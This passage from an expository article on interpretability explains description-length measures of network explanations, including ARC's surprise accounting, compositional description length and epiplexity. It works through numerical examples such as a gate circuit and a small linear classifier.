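Small samples can also lead to false claims about how a network works. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The price of knowing how a network computes* that estimates from 100 prompts supported false claims 38% of the time when the true value was close to the threshold. The networks they tested included ten training runs of one language model. The runs were about equally accurate, but some used one attention head for the same task, some used two and others used at least three.

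### Counting surprise in bits

ARC also has a way to score heuristic explanations, called surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

This is a two-part code. The first term is the number of coincidences identified in the explanation, and the second is the number of bits needed to describe the behavior once the reader knows about them.

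ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that always outputs TRUE. It has eight inputs, so there are 256 cases, and without an explanation each takes one bit. Noticing that the last gate is an OR costs one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each case then takes only log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. Further patterns in the gates give these totals:

| What the explanation points out | Explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
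|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| One half is the exact negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits to the explanation and saves only slightly more than 15. It is useful only when combined with the pattern of AND and OR gates, so a search that required a clear gain at every step would miss the best explanation. The explanation in the last row is also a full proof, but ARC does not expect explanations to be full proofs in general.

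ARC also doesn't expect its explanations to be readable. In *Competing with sampling*, it allows an explanation to be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, because only an algorithm has to use it.

### Compositional description length

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, include the human reader in the calculation. They treat what the network computes as the data in a two-part code and the explanation as the model:

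total length = complexity of the explanation + bits needed to correct it

The number of bits needed to correct an explanation's errors measures its faithfulness. Researchers have the network's exact weights, so they can calculate these errors. Gauderis and colleagues therefore set a permitted error and look for the simplest explanation within it, as in rate-distortion theory. The limit applies to each part of the network separately, so a reader must be able to rebuild every part from its explanation to within that error. This excludes explanations that produce the same outputs by a different computation, and empty ones such as "a mathematical function".

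The complexity of an explanation depends on who reads it, which makes it hard to calculate. But it has an upper bound:

complexity of the explanation ≤ representation complexity + interpretation complexity

Representation complexity is the number of bits used to describe the network's parts and the wiring between them. Interpretation complexity is the number used to describe how to translate those parts into human terms. Gauderis and colleagues call the sum of the two the compositional description length. It is an upper bound on the length of the best explanation, because anyone who has the parts, the wiring and the translation can work out the explanation. Lowering the sum does not necessarily shorten the best explanation, which may already be far below the bound.

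They calculate representation complexity for a small linear classifier that takes 64 input numbers and scores two animals and two colors. A description uses 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box (a part of the classifier) or wire (a connection). The first description treats the whole classifier as one box. The second has three boxes: a hidden layer that reads 32 of the inputs, an animal box that reads the hidden layer, and a color box that reads the hidden layer and the other 32 inputs. The third is the same as the second but without the wire from the hidden layer to the color box.

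| Description | Boxes and wires | Weights | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 3 | 256 | 48 + 2,048 = 2,096 |
| Color box reads the hidden layer | 10 | 208 | 160 + 1,664 = 1,824 |
| Color box reads only its own inputs | 9 | 200 | 144 + 1,600 = 1,744 |

All three descriptions are supposed to give the same outputs, so removing the wire is allowed only if the color box did not really use it.

An even shorter description exists, although the paper does not consider it. Because the classifier is linear, the hidden layer and the animal box can be multiplied into a single box with 64 weights. The description then has two boxes, five wires and 128 weights, and takes 1,136 bits. But it no longer includes the hidden layer, so it can't support explanations that refer to that layer's values.

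Existing methods differ in how much of the original network they preserve. Gauderis and colleagues note that transcoders must match each part they replace, while attribution graphs must match only the network as a whole. Researchers train weight-sparse transformers from scratch, so these models do not explain an existing network. Looser requirements leave more room for a short description but make it harder to trace a claim back to a part of the original network.

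### Whether shorter means easier to understand

The totals in the classifier example cover only representation complexity. Whether a shorter description is also a better explanation depends on what Gauderis and colleagues call the parsimony criterion:

bits saved in representation ≥ bits added to interpretation

Removing the wire to the color box saves 80 bits. This is an improvement unless the new parts take more than 80 extra bits to interpret, and Gauderis and colleagues argue that separating animals from colors adds none. Merging the two boxes on the animal path saves another 608 bits. The merge could still make things worse overall if the hidden layer represented something recognizable, such as the presence of fur, because the reader would then have to work that out from 64 weights.

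Gauderis and colleagues propose a code that gives shorter codewords to descriptions that are easier to interpret, for instance because they are sparse or hierarchical. They do not measure interpretation complexity, which varies with the reader's knowledge and goals. If the code ranks descriptions correctly, compression always satisfies the criterion. But this argument is close to assuming its conclusion, since someone must already know which descriptions are easier to interpret.

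The hope that such a code exists rests on a conjecture called the principle of explanatory optimism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider it necessary for the field to succeed. Gauderis and colleagues use the weak version, which is roughly that people can understand most of the important behavior of a system whose implicit knowledge is not too complex. If so, people can often recognize the regularities that let a network perform well, and removing everything else should leave something understandable.

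None of the paper's formal results depends on the conjecture. Gauderis and colleagues add that if the conjecture fails for some network, the search for a shorter description under their code will also fail. But in practice, a failed search might only mean that the search method was poor.

A very short description can also be useless to a reader. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, without human data. The rules of a game, the training algorithm and the random seed form a short program that outputs all of the network's weights, provided training is exactly repeatable. By Kolmogorov complexity, the weights therefore contain almost no information. The program has no residual, but a reader learns nothing from it about how the network chooses a move.

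### Readers with limited computation

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, so the AlphaZero program counts as short even though running it means repeating the whole training. Finzi and colleagues add a time limit to the two-part code. Among all programs P that assign probabilities to the data and run in at most T steps, they choose the one that minimizes

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(data))

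The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with this much time can extract. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to the same observer.

Pseudorandom numbers, which look like coin tosses to anyone without the secret key, show how this differs from the usual measures. Assuming that generators of such numbers exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that their output has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. For three sources of a million bits, the approximate values are:

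| Source | Ordinary entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating 0s and 1s, with a random first bit | 1 | A few bits | Very small |
| Coin tosses | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Very small |
| Pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit key | 256 | Almost 1,000,000 | Very small |

If a network's weights contained a table of pseudorandom output, a researcher without the key could not find the table's short description.

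Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training a network on the data. Before each training step, a sender encodes the next token using the network's current predictions, and a receiver trains an identical copy on the decoded tokens. The total number of bits sent, minus the number needed if every token were encoded at the final loss, approximates the information the network has learned from the data. If the loss averages 4 bits per token over a million training tokens and ends at 3, the estimate is a million bits. This method is a heuristic. Their more rigorous method usually gives a lower number but often ranks datasets in a similar order.

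Epiplexity assumes an observer that has limited time but can use a program with billions of learned numbers, which no person could read. It was not designed to measure how well people understand a network, but Gauderis and colleagues suggest it as a starting point because ordinary description length assumes a reader with unlimited computation. Finzi and colleagues note that the definition also works with other limits, such as a memory limit. A version for people would have to limit how many parts they keep in mind at once and how many steps they can follow. Independent additivity, which Ayonrinde and colleagues require of SAEs, is a simple rule of this kind because it lets people understand each latent without considering the others.
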